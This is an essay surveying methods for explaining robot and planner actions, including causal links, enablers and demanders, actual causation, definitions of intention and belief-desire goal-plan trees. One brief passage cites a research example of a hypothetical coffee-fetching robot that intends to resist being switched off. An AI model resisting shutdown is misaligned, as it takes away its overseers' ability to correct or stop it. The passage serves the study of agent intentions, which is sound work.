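An operator who has watched a single run may want to know which parts of it were due to circumstances. Zhang and Darwiche (2024), in *Which Actions Are Always Necessary in Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning?*, give the example of a student who watches a surgeon and wonders whether a certain incision is part of every such operation or was a response to a complication. Their method needs a record of the states and actions in the run and a model of the actions, but no access to the planner.

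In the main example, a car has to get from A to E, and any move can cause a flat tyre. The car drives from A to B and gets a flat, picks up a spare at B, changes the tyre, drives to C and then drives to E. All five actions were necessary in this run. If the first move hadn't caused a flat, however, the car could have skipped the spare and the tyre change, so only the three moves are *always necessary*.

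To find such actions, Zhang and Darwiche first generalise the causal link. A later action justifies an earlier one if the earlier one could have made true a condition the later one requires, the condition wasn't already true, and nothing in between undid it. An action is necessary if a chain of such justifications leads from it to the goal. The action only has to be one that could have helped, so if the first attempt to change the tyre fails and the second succeeds, the first still counts as necessary.

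The program then draws the justifications as a graph. In the tyre example, two paths lead from the first move to the second. One goes through picking up the spare and changing the tyre, and the other goes directly, because the first move might have left the tyre intact. Blocking the path through the spare leaves the direct one open, so the goal is cut off only when every link out of the first move is blocked. In general, any set of links that separates the starting conditions from the goal gives a set of actions, at least one of which the agent must perform. If that set contains only one action, the action is always necessary.

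Larger sets are useful where one action can replace another. In a second example, a robot holds a hot block that may explode when put down, destroying whatever is underneath. After exploding, the block is cold and safe to move. The goal is to put it on the table without destroying the table, so the robot first puts it on one spare block and then, if it hasn't exploded, on another. In a run where it explodes on the second spare block, the method shows that the robot had to use at least one of the two spare blocks, and that putting the cold block on the table was always necessary.

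If the block explodes on the first spare block and the robot carries out the same actions anyway, the method now classes putting it there as always necessary. This is because the definition considers only actions that were necessary in the run itself, and the second placement no longer was. So "always" covers different outcomes of the actions that mattered in one run, and an action can be always necessary in this sense even though another action from the same run could have replaced it. Zhang and Darwiche give worked examples but no running times, so it is unclear how well the method handles long runs.

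### From links to sentences

Operators will seldom want to read a proof or a graph. Collins, in *Argumentation for Evaluative Explanations of PDDL Plans*, extracts the causal structure of a finished plan and uses it to advise a warehouse supervisor when something goes wrong. (PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems.) In her example, two robots deliver four packages in 14 actions, and the first robot fails to pick up package 4. Following the dependencies forward shows that only the delivery of package 4 fails, because the other robot handles the remaining three. The program compares this result with the supervisor's chosen rule for when to intervene, and prints a recommendation with its reasons. In the example, the rule is to intervene only if the fault affects certain pairs of deliveries, so the program advises against intervening.

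*PlanVerb*, by Canal, Krivić and colleagues, presents a more general tool for describing plans in English. Someone first tags each action in the planning model with a verb, a subject and any further phrases, much as Katz's system needs handwritten wording for each aim. PlanVerb then uses causal links to join the sentences. If an action and all the steps between it and a later action link to that later action, the program can put them in one sentence with "so" or a similar phrase. For links that skip over unrelated steps, it adds "later". The user can choose among five levels of explanation, from a bare list of actions to one that includes every link.

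When asked why it grasped a paper, a robot using PlanVerb answers that picking it up from the desk "will allow me to later place the paper at the office shelf". This answer is short and useful, but another of Canal and colleagues' examples is less successful. When the user asks why the robot went to the kitchen, the answer lists four things that being there makes possible: checking the kitchen, finding one person, locating another, and moving from the kitchen to the desk. The last is a causal link, since the robot has to be in the kitchen to leave it, but it is hardly a reason for going there.

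## Intended effects, side effects and needed repairs

PlanVerb's answer about the kitchen implies that the robot went there partly in order to leave. Lindner and Olz argue that causal links can easily lead to this sort of mistake. Explanation tools usually take a causal link to mean that the robot did the first action *in order to* do the second. That is often right, but the link looks the same whether the robot wanted the effect or merely had to deal with it afterwards.

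### Where causal links mislead

In Lindner and Olz's main example, someone asks a robot to serve a coke from the fridge and to make sure that there is always coke in the fridge. The fridge has room for only one. The robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling has as a precondition that the fridge contains no coke, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling, and another from refilling to the goal. If we read these links as purposes, we get the explanation that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge.

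Lindner and Olz show that a program can't always avoid the mistake by preferring links to goals. This can work when the goal is "coke served", because serving the coke is linked directly to that goal. But suppose the goal is to be paid, and the robot is paid only after it has served the coke. Serving then has no direct link to a goal. It is linked to two other actions, getting paid and refilling the fridge, and the links don't show that only getting paid is a reason for serving.

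A program could also drop the language of purpose and print that serving the coke "results in" an empty fridge, which "enables" refilling it. This is true, but it doesn't tell an operator what the robot was trying to do. Lindner and Olz add that a robot that talks like this may not seem like a competent agent.

Causal links are ambiguous in a different way when two actions achieve the same thing, a case called *overdetermination*. Suppose a person orders coffee with water. The robot's goal contains three facts: a drink has been served, coffee has been served, and water has been served. Serving either one makes "a drink has been served" true, so it is unclear which one the robot served in order to serve a drink. A person would probably choose the coffee, because water usually comes on the side, but the plan doesn't contain that information. Picking the first or last action that makes the fact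 true won't help, because the planner has no reason to prefer one order over the other.

Sometimes the causal link an operator needs is missing. A robot passes too close to a person on its way to its destination, which breaks a norm about personal space. It then apologises because it has the goal of leaving no such violation uncompensated. The causal links connect the apology to that goal but not to the close pass, because a robot can apologise at any time and so the violation isn't a precondition. They therefore don't provide the obvious explanation, that the robot apologised because it had passed too close.

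These problems also affect summaries. Explanation programs often shorten a chain by leaving out its middle, which assumes that causal links are transitive. This works when someone turns on a coffee machine in order to press the "brew" button, and presses the button in order to have coffee. In the fridge example, it gives "serving coke achieves there being coke in the fridge". Lindner and Olz point out that this is wrong on any reading, whether or not it is phrased in terms of purpose.

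### Enablers and demanders

Lindner and Olz's solution is to separate facts that make a later action possible, which they call *enablers*, from facts that make it necessary, which they call *demanders*. They define a demander by a counterfactual. Take a plan A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁ and a fact e that holds just before action Aₜ. Then e is a demander of Aₜ if the following is true:

If e had been false at that moment, the robot could have skipped Aₜ and still reached the goal by carrying out some or all of the actions after it, in the same order.

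In the fridge example, "There is no coke in the fridge" is true just after the robot has served the coke. If it were false, the robot could stop, because the person would have a coke and the fridge would contain one too. So the empty fridge is a demander of refilling. Likewise, the violation produced by the close pass is a demander of the apology, because without that violation the robot would already have reached its goal without apologizing. The definition doesn't require a demander to be a precondition, so it covers the connection that causal links leave out.

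The empty fridge makes refilling both possible and necessary. To separate these roles, Lindner and Olz reserve the term *proper enabler* for a precondition that is not a demander. They then replace causal links with two kinds of link, both starting at the action that produces a fact. An enabler link runs to an action for which the fact is a proper enabler, and a demander link runs to an action that the fact makes necessary. The program can then print that serving the coke results in an empty fridge, "which requires refilling the fridge".

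The role of a fact can depend on how someone phrases the goal. Suppose a robot carries a chair from the office into the hallway. If the goal is for the chair to be in the hallway, the fact that it is in the office merely enables the action. If the goal is to get the chair out of the office, the same fact is a demander. Lindner and Olz see this as an advantage, and it matches how people talk. But a carelessly worded goal can also change the explanation without changing what the robot does.

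They tried the method on TIAGo, a robot from PAL Robotics. It starts in an office and has to get to the lab next door while keeping lab noise out of the office. It asks someone to open the door, drives through, and asks someone to close it. Asking for the door to be closed has no preconditions, so causal links could not connect it to the earlier request. The demander link does: opening the door let the noise in, and this requires closing it. Computing all the links and sentences took 120 milliseconds, and the program has to do so only once per plan. (In the printed model, the robot can drive to the lab whenever it is in the office, so a planner could ignore the door. Presumably the version on the robot also required the door to be open.)

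The plan has only three steps, though. Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so the method could become very slow on long plans. They leave unsolved how to handle overdetermination and how to shorten chains safely. They didn't test the explanations on people, and they list open questions about when a robot should give an explanation and how it should word it.

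Another weakness of the definition is that it relies heavily on Lindner and Olz's assumption that the plan contains no superfluous actions. Suppose the robot at the dock pointlessly puts drive 5 down and picks it up again. The rest of the plan would work without either action, whatever was in slot 1. "Drive 1 is in slot 1" therefore passes the test for a demander of putting drive 5 down, and so does almost any other irrelevant fact.

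A demander can also be too general to be useful. Light 2 is not green just before the robot removes drive 2. If it had been green, the goal would already have been reached, so the fact that it is not green is a demander of the removal. But this fact is also a demander of every other step until the light changes, so "The light wasn't green" is about as uninformative as the end goal, which Katz rejected as an answer.

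The most serious weakness is that the result depends on how the model describes the world. Suppose the model has separate facts for "there is coke in the fridge" and "there is free space in the fridge", and refilling requires free space. The test changes one fact at a time, so making "there is free space" false does not put a coke in the fridge. The free space is therefore a proper enabler, and the program adds an enabler link from serving to refilling. Likewise, in the kitchen example, making "the robot is in the kitchen" false does not put the robot back at the desk, so being in the kitchen is a proper enabler of leaving it. Lindner and Olz's wording for enabler links is still true in these cases, because it means only that one thing enables another, but an enabler link is not enough to justify "in order to".

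### The causal plan graph and the fridge

The causal plan graph gives the same false purpose in the fridge example, even though it links intentions as well as events. Suppose "serve coke" and "refill fridge" are both top-level aims, and the final state contains the fact "coke in fridge". The graph links this fact to the aim that made it true, "refill fridge". It then links that aim to its precondition, "fridge is empty", and the precondition to "serve coke". If the operator asks why the robot served the coke and selects "coke in fridge" as the end goal, the resulting explanation is that the robot wanted an empty fridge so that it could refill it.

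The error arises because Katz treats each fact in the graph as something "that the planner intends to make true". That is reasonable for "slot 2 is empty", but false for "fridge is empty". The robot's planner does not keep an explicit list of effects, so his program has to add the links from facts to aims afterwards, which makes part of the supposedly recorded chain a reconstruction. Such a link shows that carrying out the aim made the fact true, but not that the planner adopted the aim in order to make the fact true.

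The causal chain also fails to explain the apology correctly. If apologising has no preconditions, the graph has no path from the apology back to the close pass. If the planner's rules allow an apology only after a violation, the violation becomes a precondition and the path exists, but the chain then implies that the robot passed closely in order to commit a violation it could apologise for.

End goals raise a separate problem because the menu can include any fact in the final state that has a path to the action. The faulty drive ends up on top of the dock because the robot had to put it somewhere. An operator who asks why the robot picked up drive 2 can therefore get the answer that it did so to have drive 2 on top of the dock. The menu can also include an empty right hand, which is another by-product.

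Marking the true goals would remove these by-products, but it would require information that the robot may not have, because its planner receives a list of aims and not a list of goal facts. Counting as goals only the effects that Katz's handwritten function marks as repeating an aim would be easier, but it would drop the green light, which is the reason the operator wanted the drive replaced.

Even perfect goal markings would not fix the fridge example, because "coke in fridge" really is a goal. Choosing the goal whose chain has the lowest total weight happens to work in the original version. With Katz's weights, the chain from "coke served" to serving has a total weight of 1, and the chain through the refill has 2. In the version where the robot gets paid, the correct chain runs from "paid" through getting paid and "coke served" to serving. Its total weight is also 2, so it ties with the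 chain through the refill. If the robot had to write a bill first, and that was another top-level aim, the correct chain would have a total weight of 3 and the false one would be chosen.

Another possible repair is to combine the two methods and stop a chain from passing through a demander. But Katz's states describe emptiness by separate facts such as "right gripping nothing", so the one-fact-at-a-time test may not identify "fridge is empty" as a demander. The program would have to treat the contents of the fridge as a single variable, with the values "coke" and "nothing", and test whether a different value would have made the refill unnecessary.

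### Actual causes

Research on causation already uses variables of this kind. *Actual causation* concerns what caused a particular event, as opposed to what generally causes events of that type. The simplest test is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. This test fails when something else would have caused the event anyway. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock breaks it, the first throw caused the damage, even though the second rock would otherwise have broken the bottle.

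The Halpern-Pearl definition deals with such cases by describing the world with variables and with equations that determine how each depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest of its three versions. The fact that X has the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X does have the value x, and the outcome does occur.
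2. There is another value x′ such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while some set of other variables (possibly none) stayed at their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. If X is a group of variables, no smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

In the rock example, the second rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first throw, the bottle stays whole, so the first throw is a cause.

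"A drink has been served" is true if the robot has served coffee, water or both. If it has served both, taking away the coffee makes no difference, because there is still the water, and holding the water fixed doesn't change this. Only taking away both changes the outcome, so the cause is the pair of actions, and each action is only part of it. In Halpern's own example with this structure, lightning and a dropped match are each enough to burn down a forest. The two older versions of the definition count each of them as a cause, because they allow us to test either one with the other removed.

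To single out the coffee, a programmer has to build its priority into the model. In *Actual Causality Canvas*, a framework for applying these definitions to real systems, Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues recommend stating such priorities explicitly. They may come from timing, as with the rocks, or from function, as when a drone's remote control overrides its autopilot. For the drinks, the programmer could add a rule that water counts as the drink only if the robot has not served coffee, which makes the coffee the cause rather than the water. A person would probably give the same answer, but the model produces it only because the programmer specified that coffee is the main drink.

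The definition is more useful for the false summary about the fridge. Use four variables, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise: S for "the robot serves the coke", E for "the fridge is then empty", R for "the robot refills the fridge" and F for "there is coke in the fridge at the end". The equations are:

E = S

R = E

F = 1 if E = 0 or R = 1, and otherwise F = 0

All four variables are 1 in the actual case. If S had been 0, R would have been 0 too, so serving caused the refill. If R had been 0, the fridge would have stayed empty, so the refill caused F, the presence of coke in the fridge at the end. But if S had been 0, there would still have been coke in the fridge, even with E, R or both held at 1. Serving the coke therefore did not cause F, which is a principled reason for the program not to shorten the chain.

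This depends on the second equation. If the robot refills the fridge whenever it has served a coke, without checking whether the fridge is empty, the equation becomes R = S. If we then hold E at 1 and set S to 0, the fridge is empty, nobody refills it, and F is 0, so serving the coke counts as a cause of the fridge containing coke. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. He suggests excluding imagined situations that are much less normal than what happened. This would presumably exclude the situation where the fridge is empty although nobody took the coke.

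Actual causation alone also isn't enough to identify purposes. Serving the coke caused the empty fridge and the refill, but the system didn't serve it to bring about either one.

### Intended outcomes

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the reasons for a choice. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money had been certain to arrive anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway.

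An action can have several reasons, none of which would have been enough alone. The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes. Let π be the agent's actual policy, π′ an alternative it could have followed, and U its utility, a number that measures how good the result is for the agent. A set of outcomes Y is intended if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. E stands for the expected value. The definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that an agent gets no credit for results that would have come about by luck.

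In the fridge example, the robot gets one point if the person gets the coke and one if there is coke in the fridge at the end. The table shows the robot's score for different plans when one outcome is guaranteed.

| Guaranteed outcome | Serve and refill | Do nothing | Serve only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The person gets the coke | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The fridge is empty after the first step | 2 | 0 | 1 |
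| There is coke in the fridge at the end | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the person were going to get the coke anyway, doing nothing would be as good as the actual plan. If the fridge were going to contain coke at the end anyway, serving without refilling would be as good. The robot therefore intended both outcomes. Guaranteeing an empty fridge doesn't make either alternative as good as the actual plan, so the empty fridge was a side effect. Causal links and the causal plan graph both miss this distinction between intended effects and side effects.

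A means to an end still counts as intended. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that must get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee. It intends all three, because it could skip any step whose result was already guaranteed. An operator would certainly want to know about the resistance to shutdown.

They also prove that if an agent intends to cause an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. A decision can also cause many outcomes that the agent doesn't intend. The distinction between the agent's model and the world matters for robots because the model can be wrong. For example, a robot that misreads a green light as red intends to clear a fault that doesn't exist.

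The definition applies to a single choice, which for a planner means the choice of a whole plan. It can show that an outcome was intended without showing the purpose of each step. In the kitchen example, the robot starts at the desk, goes to the kitchen to check it, and has to finish at the desk. Being in the kitchen is an intended outcome, since the robot could have skipped the trip there if it had been in the kitchen anyway. Being there makes two later actions possible, checking the kitchen and leaving it, but only the check is a reason for going. The program therefore has to evaluate each link between actions rather than only marking facts as intended or unintended.

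### When "in order to" is justified

The same idea can be adapted to a single link, where an earlier action supplies a fact that a later action needs. The program removes the earlier action from the plan but lets the later one go ahead as if it had that fact. It may also drop any later steps that are no longer necessary. If the robot would still reach all its goals, the link gives a reason for the earlier action. For example, if the kitchen robot could check the kitchen from the desk, it wouldn't need the trip, so it went to the kitchen in order to check it. But if it could carry out the step of leaving the kitchen without having gone there, the kitchen would remain unchecked, so leaving was not a reason for going.

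This test also gives the right answer for the fridge. If the robot could refill the fridge without first serving the coke, the person would still have no coke, so the robot didn't serve it in order to refill the fridge. In the version where the robot gets paid, it would reach both goals if it could collect the money without serving anything, so it served the coke in order to be paid. Splitting "empty" and "free space" into separate facts doesn't change either result. When an action has several reasons that are only sufficient together, the program has to test groups of links and keep the smallest group that works, as in Ward and colleagues' definition. That could be slow for long plans, and the test is still a proposal that hasn't been tried on real robots.

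An apparently simpler approach is to record why the planner added each action. A partial-order planner could note whether it supplied a fact by adding an action or by reusing one already in the plan. If it first adds "serve coke" to get the coke to the person, and later uses the same action to explain how the fridge becomes empty, the record will show that emptying the fridge was not the original reason for the action.

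But the planner might deal with the fridge first. It could choose refilling as the way to have coke in the fridge at the end, add "serve coke" to make room, and only then register that this action also gets the coke to the person. "The robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge" would then describe the search accurately but explain the action badly. The order in which a planner considers its goals can be arbitrary, and an operator who asks what an action was for is unlikely to care about it. The search history is valuable for finding faults in the planner, but the program should check it against the finished plan before using it to state an action's purpose.

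To support "in order to", a record must therefore identify the goals separately from everything else that is true at the end, as well as list which action supplied which fact. For each link, it must show whether the earlier action was done for the sake of the later one or the plan merely used its effects later. For each repair, it must include the fact that made the repair necessary, even if that fact was not a precondition. If two actions achieve the same goal, the record should either give a reason for crediting one of them or credit both. With this information, the robot can explain that it served the coke because someone had asked for it, and that it then had to refill the fridge because serving the coke had left it empty.

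## What an explanation must contain besides a goal

"I served the coke because someone asked for it" gives the robot's goal and where the goal came from. It doesn't mention that the robot knew there was a coke in the fridge, or why it used that one instead of buying another. People often include such details when they explain what someone did on purpose, and several researchers conclude that autonomous systems should include them too. Their argument has three premises:

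1. People explain deliberate actions mainly by beliefs, desires and preferences.
2. People use the same concepts to explain what robots do.
3. People understand an explanation more easily if it uses concepts they would use themselves.

### How people explain deliberate actions

The first premise comes mainly from the psychologist Bertram Malle. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, argues that people sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional, and explain the two differently. They explain unintentional behaviour by mechanical causes and intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons. To count as intentional, an action has to meet at least five conditions. The agent must have:

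- a desire for some outcome,
- a belief that the action would lead to it,
- an intention to perform the action,
- the skill to perform it, and
- awareness of fulfilling the intention while acting.

In this theory, a desire represents the end, and beliefs represent the path to it. Someone can desire anything, including what other people do, but can intend only their own actions. Unlike a desire, an intention results from some reasoning and brings a commitment to act.

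In psychology's standard textbook theory, people explain behaviour by noticing which factors it varies with. Malle offers an alternative in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*. Another common approach sorts explanations into those that cite the situation and those that cite the person's character. Knobe and Malle point out that "he ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room" doesn't clearly fit either category. It cites a belief, which they count as a reason, along with desires and *valuings*. They say that explanations of intentional behaviour most commonly refer to reasons. A valuing expresses a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. In work on software agents, it usually means a stated preference for one option over another.

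The theory applies only to deliberate actions. If the robot at the dock drops a drive because its gripper slipped, an operator will expect an explanation about the gripper, not about the robot's beliefs or preferences. An explanation program therefore has to distinguish the robot's deliberate actions from unintended events.

### From people to robots

For the second premise, *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues cites two studies in which people used beliefs and desires to explain robots' behaviour. One is by Maartje de Graaf and Malle (2019), and Datteri's *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025) describes it as a fine-grained analysis of people's verbal explanations. That analysis is good evidence about the words people choose, but it doesn't establish whether they think a robot really has beliefs. Datteri notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have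 set out to investigate that.

According to Miller, De Graaf and Malle argue that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the framework they use for human behaviour. This is plausible, but people apply that framework very freely. Malle mentions a classic 1944 experiment in which people applied it to triangles moving around in space. So the fact that people describe a robot in these terms is weak evidence that the terms suit the robot.

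The third premise links familiar concepts to good explanations. Winikoff and colleagues argue that such concepts should make explanations easier to understand, and participants in their two surveys tended to prefer explanations that included valuings. But people can prefer an explanation without understanding the system any better.

Even if all three premises are true, they only support a choice of vocabulary. A program could satisfy them by inventing a suitable belief and preference for every action. BDI agents are attractive because they already store beliefs and goals, so an explanation can use those familiar terms and still describe what the agent stored.

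### Words that suggest a mind

One objection is that "I believed" and "I preferred" suggest a mind that the system doesn't have. Some evidence suggests this could mislead people. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* (2023) reports that people also interpret robots' behaviour by attributing second-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs) to them. Robots arguably act mainly on beliefs about things around them, and have no working model of other minds. An operator who hears that the robot "believes" drive 2 is faulty might assume that it also knows she hasn't noticed the red light, and expect it to warn her.

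A BDI agent has rough counterparts for three of Malle's conditions, desire, belief and intention, and perhaps for a fourth, skill, since its program contains actions it can carry out. It has no clear counterpart for awareness, and an execution log that marks the current step is a very weak substitute. It also has no close counterpart for valuings, because Malle defines them by feeling and the software has only a ranking of options.

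One reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired much of the research on how people attribute mental states to robots. Datteri notes that, on one interpretation, Dennett was an instrumentalist. Instrumentalists treat talk of beliefs and desires as a tool for predicting behaviour that works equally well whether or not those states exist. This defence is reasonable as long as the predictions are right, but it doesn't help the operator who is waiting for a warning that the robot can't give.

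Another reply is that ordinary talk of beliefs commits people to less than the objection assumes. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that there is no good evidence that people think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. People may instead think of beliefs as patterns in how someone lives, which put an action in context. If so, "the robot believed that Ann was out" needn't suggest a little mind inside the machine. But a listener who thinks of beliefs as patterns may miss the advantage of recorded explanations, which is that the stored belief did help to produce the action.

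An explanation doesn't have to match the system's internal format. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) recommend that agents present their decisions in terms of familiar beliefs, goals and activities, however the agents encode those decisions internally. Designers of a BDI agent can also tell operators exactly what each word refers to. "Belief" means a fact the agent has stored, and "preference" means the rule it uses to rank its options.

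This seems enough to justify the vocabulary for what it literally describes, but people can still draw further conclusions from it. Langley and colleagues suggest judging explanations partly by whether people can predict the agent's behaviour afterwards. That would test the objection directly, because an operator with a false picture of the robot's mind should make worse predictions.

### Goal-plan trees

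Winikoff and colleagues find an agent's reasons using a *goal-plan tree*, which shows the ways a BDI agent can reach a goal through sub-goals and actions. Depending on its type, a goal requires the agent either to complete every branch, in a fixed sequence or in any order, or to choose one. Where the agent must choose, each option can have a condition that must hold first.

Their example is about Jo, an academic who needs coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and its machine needs a staff card. His colleague Ann has a machine in her office that makes good coffee from pods. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee. The tree for an agent in Jo's position looks like this:

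- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **Get kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available (in sequence)
    - **Get a staff card** (choose one)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee in the kitchen
  - **Get office coffee**, if Ann is in her office (in sequence)
    - Go to the office
    - Get a pod
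    - Get coffee in the office
  - **Get shop coffee**, if the agent has money (in sequence)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee in the shop

The explanation program needs this tree, a list of the actions the agent performed, and a record of which conditions held. When someone asks about an action the agent didn't perform, the program answers only that the agent didn't do it. Otherwise it collects desires, beliefs and valuings. The rules below follow Winikoff's 2026 version.

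**Desires** are the goals above the action in the tree, except those that offer a choice. "I wanted to get coffee" is less informative than "I wanted to get office coffee", so the program keeps only the chosen option.

The program includes three kinds of beliefs in an explanation. The first kind is the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, since the agent couldn't have reached the action unless they held. The program leaves out a precondition if an earlier step in a fixed sequence made it true. For example, being at the shop doesn't help to explain getting coffee there, because the earlier step of going to the shop put the agent there. The second kind is the condition on each option that led to the action, and the third is the failed conditions that ruled out other options.

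**Valuings** cover the options that remained open. If the agent could have chosen another option, the program reports that the agent preferred the one it chose.

These rules change slightly with the kind of choice. Some agents try options in a fixed order and take the first one whose condition holds. The program then reports only the earlier options that failed, and no preference. If the options exclude each other, the condition on the chosen one implies that the others were unavailable, so the program reports neither their conditions nor a preference.

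Many of the "desires" in these explanations are intentions by Malle's definitions. For example, the agent chose "get kitchen coffee" after considering its options. The explanation omits the original desire, to get coffee, because that goal offers a choice. The omission could confuse an operator who can't guess the desire, but hardly matters otherwise.

### Six reasons for getting a card

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card is also available and the agent has money, but Ann is not in her office. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

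The program starts at "get own card" and works up the tree. The action requires the agent to have its own card, which is also the condition on this option. The goal above it, "get a staff card", offers a choice, so it adds no desire, but it does add a valuing because the agent could have borrowed a colleague's card. The next goal, "get kitchen coffee", is a sequence, so it adds a desire. Its condition, that a staff card is available, adds a belief. At the top, the agent chose between three sources of coffee. Ann's absence ruled out the office, which adds another belief, and the shop was possible, which adds another valuing.

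| Factor in Winikoff's answer | Kind | In a chain from goal to action? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted to get kitchen coffee | Desire | Yes |
| It had its own card | Belief | No |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred getting its own card to getting a colleague's | Valuing | No |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

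A causal chain like Katz's would run from having coffee, through getting it in the kitchen and having a card, to getting the card. It would include at most the first factor in the table. The agent's own card was a precondition of the action, so a chain that stops at the action omits it. Most of the other omitted factors are about choices, but a causal plan graph describes only the plan the robot adopted.

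A goal-plan tree could also explain why the robot picked up drive 2 with its right hand. The tree could allow the robot to remove the drive with either hand, provided that arm can reach the slot. If the left arm couldn't reach, the explanation would include the robot's belief that it couldn't. If both arms could reach, the explanation would include a preference for the right hand.

The six factors are also incomplete, because they leave out the most useful part of the chain, which is that the coffee machine in the kitchen needs a card. Winikoff and colleagues' earlier version can supply this through a *preparatory* factor, of the form "I did this in order to be able to do that later". It applies if a later action requires the effect of an earlier one and can only happen after it. Strictly, getting one's own card fails this test, because a colleague's card would do as well. But the method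 also allows preparatory links between goals, and "get a staff card" does have to come before getting coffee in the kitchen. These links don't distinguish enablers from demanders, however, so "in order to" would be as misleading for the coke and the fridge as it was with ordinary causal links.

The six factors also overlap somewhat, since a staff card is available if the agent has its own card. Six factors are a lot for such a small action, but a question that names an alternative can remove several of them.

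The valuings need the most caution. In Winikoff's 2026 rules, the program infers a preference from the agent's choice of one available option over another, rather than looking it up. If the agent chose at random, the program would still report that the agent preferred kitchen coffee. This part of the answer is therefore a reconstruction, even though the tree and the list of actions come from the agent.

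The 2026 paper notes that programmers can make the preferences more explicit by labelling the options, as Winikoff and colleagues did earlier. They labelled each source of coffee with its quality, cost and distance. Jo cares most about quality, then money, then distance. When the agent pays at the shop, the program can explain that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. If quality and price are equally important and the shop is nearby, the program instead cites the shop's better quality and shorter distance.

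Labels would be especially useful for the question about the card. By Jo's ranking, an agent with money should have gone to the shop, so "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" raises a new question. For this situation, Winikoff and colleagues offer the wording that the agent chose poorer coffee because it was cheaper and closer, although quality was most important. This still depends on the agent having used these labels to make its choice, rather than someone having added them for the explanation.

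### Where the intention came from

The tree starts with the goal of getting coffee and doesn't explain why the agent had that goal. Katz's chains have the same limitation, since they leave out the person who demonstrated the job. Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, propose a way to trace an action to the intention behind it, and that intention to whatever caused it. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022), a preliminary report on this approach, notes that an earlier formal account of what agents know about causes didn't include their motivations.

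Rostamigiv and Khan describe the world as a sequence of actions, each of which can change facts. Agents' knowledge and goals can change too. An agent ranks its goals by priority, and the goals may conflict. Its intentions are the highest-priority goals that are consistent with each other and with what it knows. Learning something new can therefore make an agent abandon an intention. An agent can also ask another to adopt a goal, and the other always agrees.

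An action causes an outcome if it makes the outcome true and no later action makes it false again. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made that action possible, or brought about conditions it needed to have its effect. Rostamigiv and Khan then define explanation as follows. An action *a* explains an outcome if either:

- *a* is a cause of the outcome, or
- another action *a′* explains the outcome, the agent that performed *a′* did so with some intention, and *a* caused that intention.

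The second part refers back to the definition itself, so an explanation can pass through several agents and intentions.

In their example, drone 1 has to reach a destination and can fly there through either of two places, here called A and B. Its highest-priority goal is to reach the destination, and a lower-priority goal is to visit A on the way. There is a thunderstorm at A, which the controller knows about and the drone doesn't. A drone can't fly to a place if it knows there is a storm there. The following events occur:

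1. Drone 1 takes off.
2. The controller informs drone 1 of the storm at A.
3. The controller requests that drone 1 visit B.
4. The controller informs drone 2 of the storm.
5. The controller sends drone 2 a request as well.
6. Drone 1 flies to B.
7. Drone 1 flies from B to the destination.

Someone asks why drone 1 visited B instead of taking its usual path through A. The flight in event 6 made "drone 1 has visited B" true, so the flight is a cause. This is correct, but the operator already knew it. A goal-recognition program identifies the intention behind the flight as visiting B. According to Rostamigiv and Khan, the drone didn't have this intention before event 3 but did afterwards. They conclude that the controller's request to drone 1 was the only cause of the intention. The request to drone 2 had no effect on it. The request to drone 1 therefore explains the visit to B under the second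 part of the definition.

This is probably more useful than the drone's goal alone, because an operator who dislikes the route now knows whom to ask. But it leaves out the storm. In Rostamigiv and Khan's analysis, the warning made the drone give up its goal of visiting A, and only the request made it intend to visit B. Yet after the warning, the only route to the destination went through B, so the drone would presumably have flown there even without the request. In that case, the storm is the better explanation.

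The definition could perhaps bring the storm into the explanation by tracing the chain back to the controller's own intention. But the controller knew about the storm from the start, so no action in the sequence caused that knowledge, and the explanation can only go back as far as the recorded events do.

It also depends heavily on the goal-recognition program, which Rostamigiv and Khan treat as a black box and assume to identify the right intention. If the drone keeps a record of its intentions, a program could look up the intention there, and this part of the explanation would no longer be a guess. At the dock, the causal plan graph could supply the path from removing drive 2 to the top-level aim, and the record of the demonstration could supply the cause of that aim.

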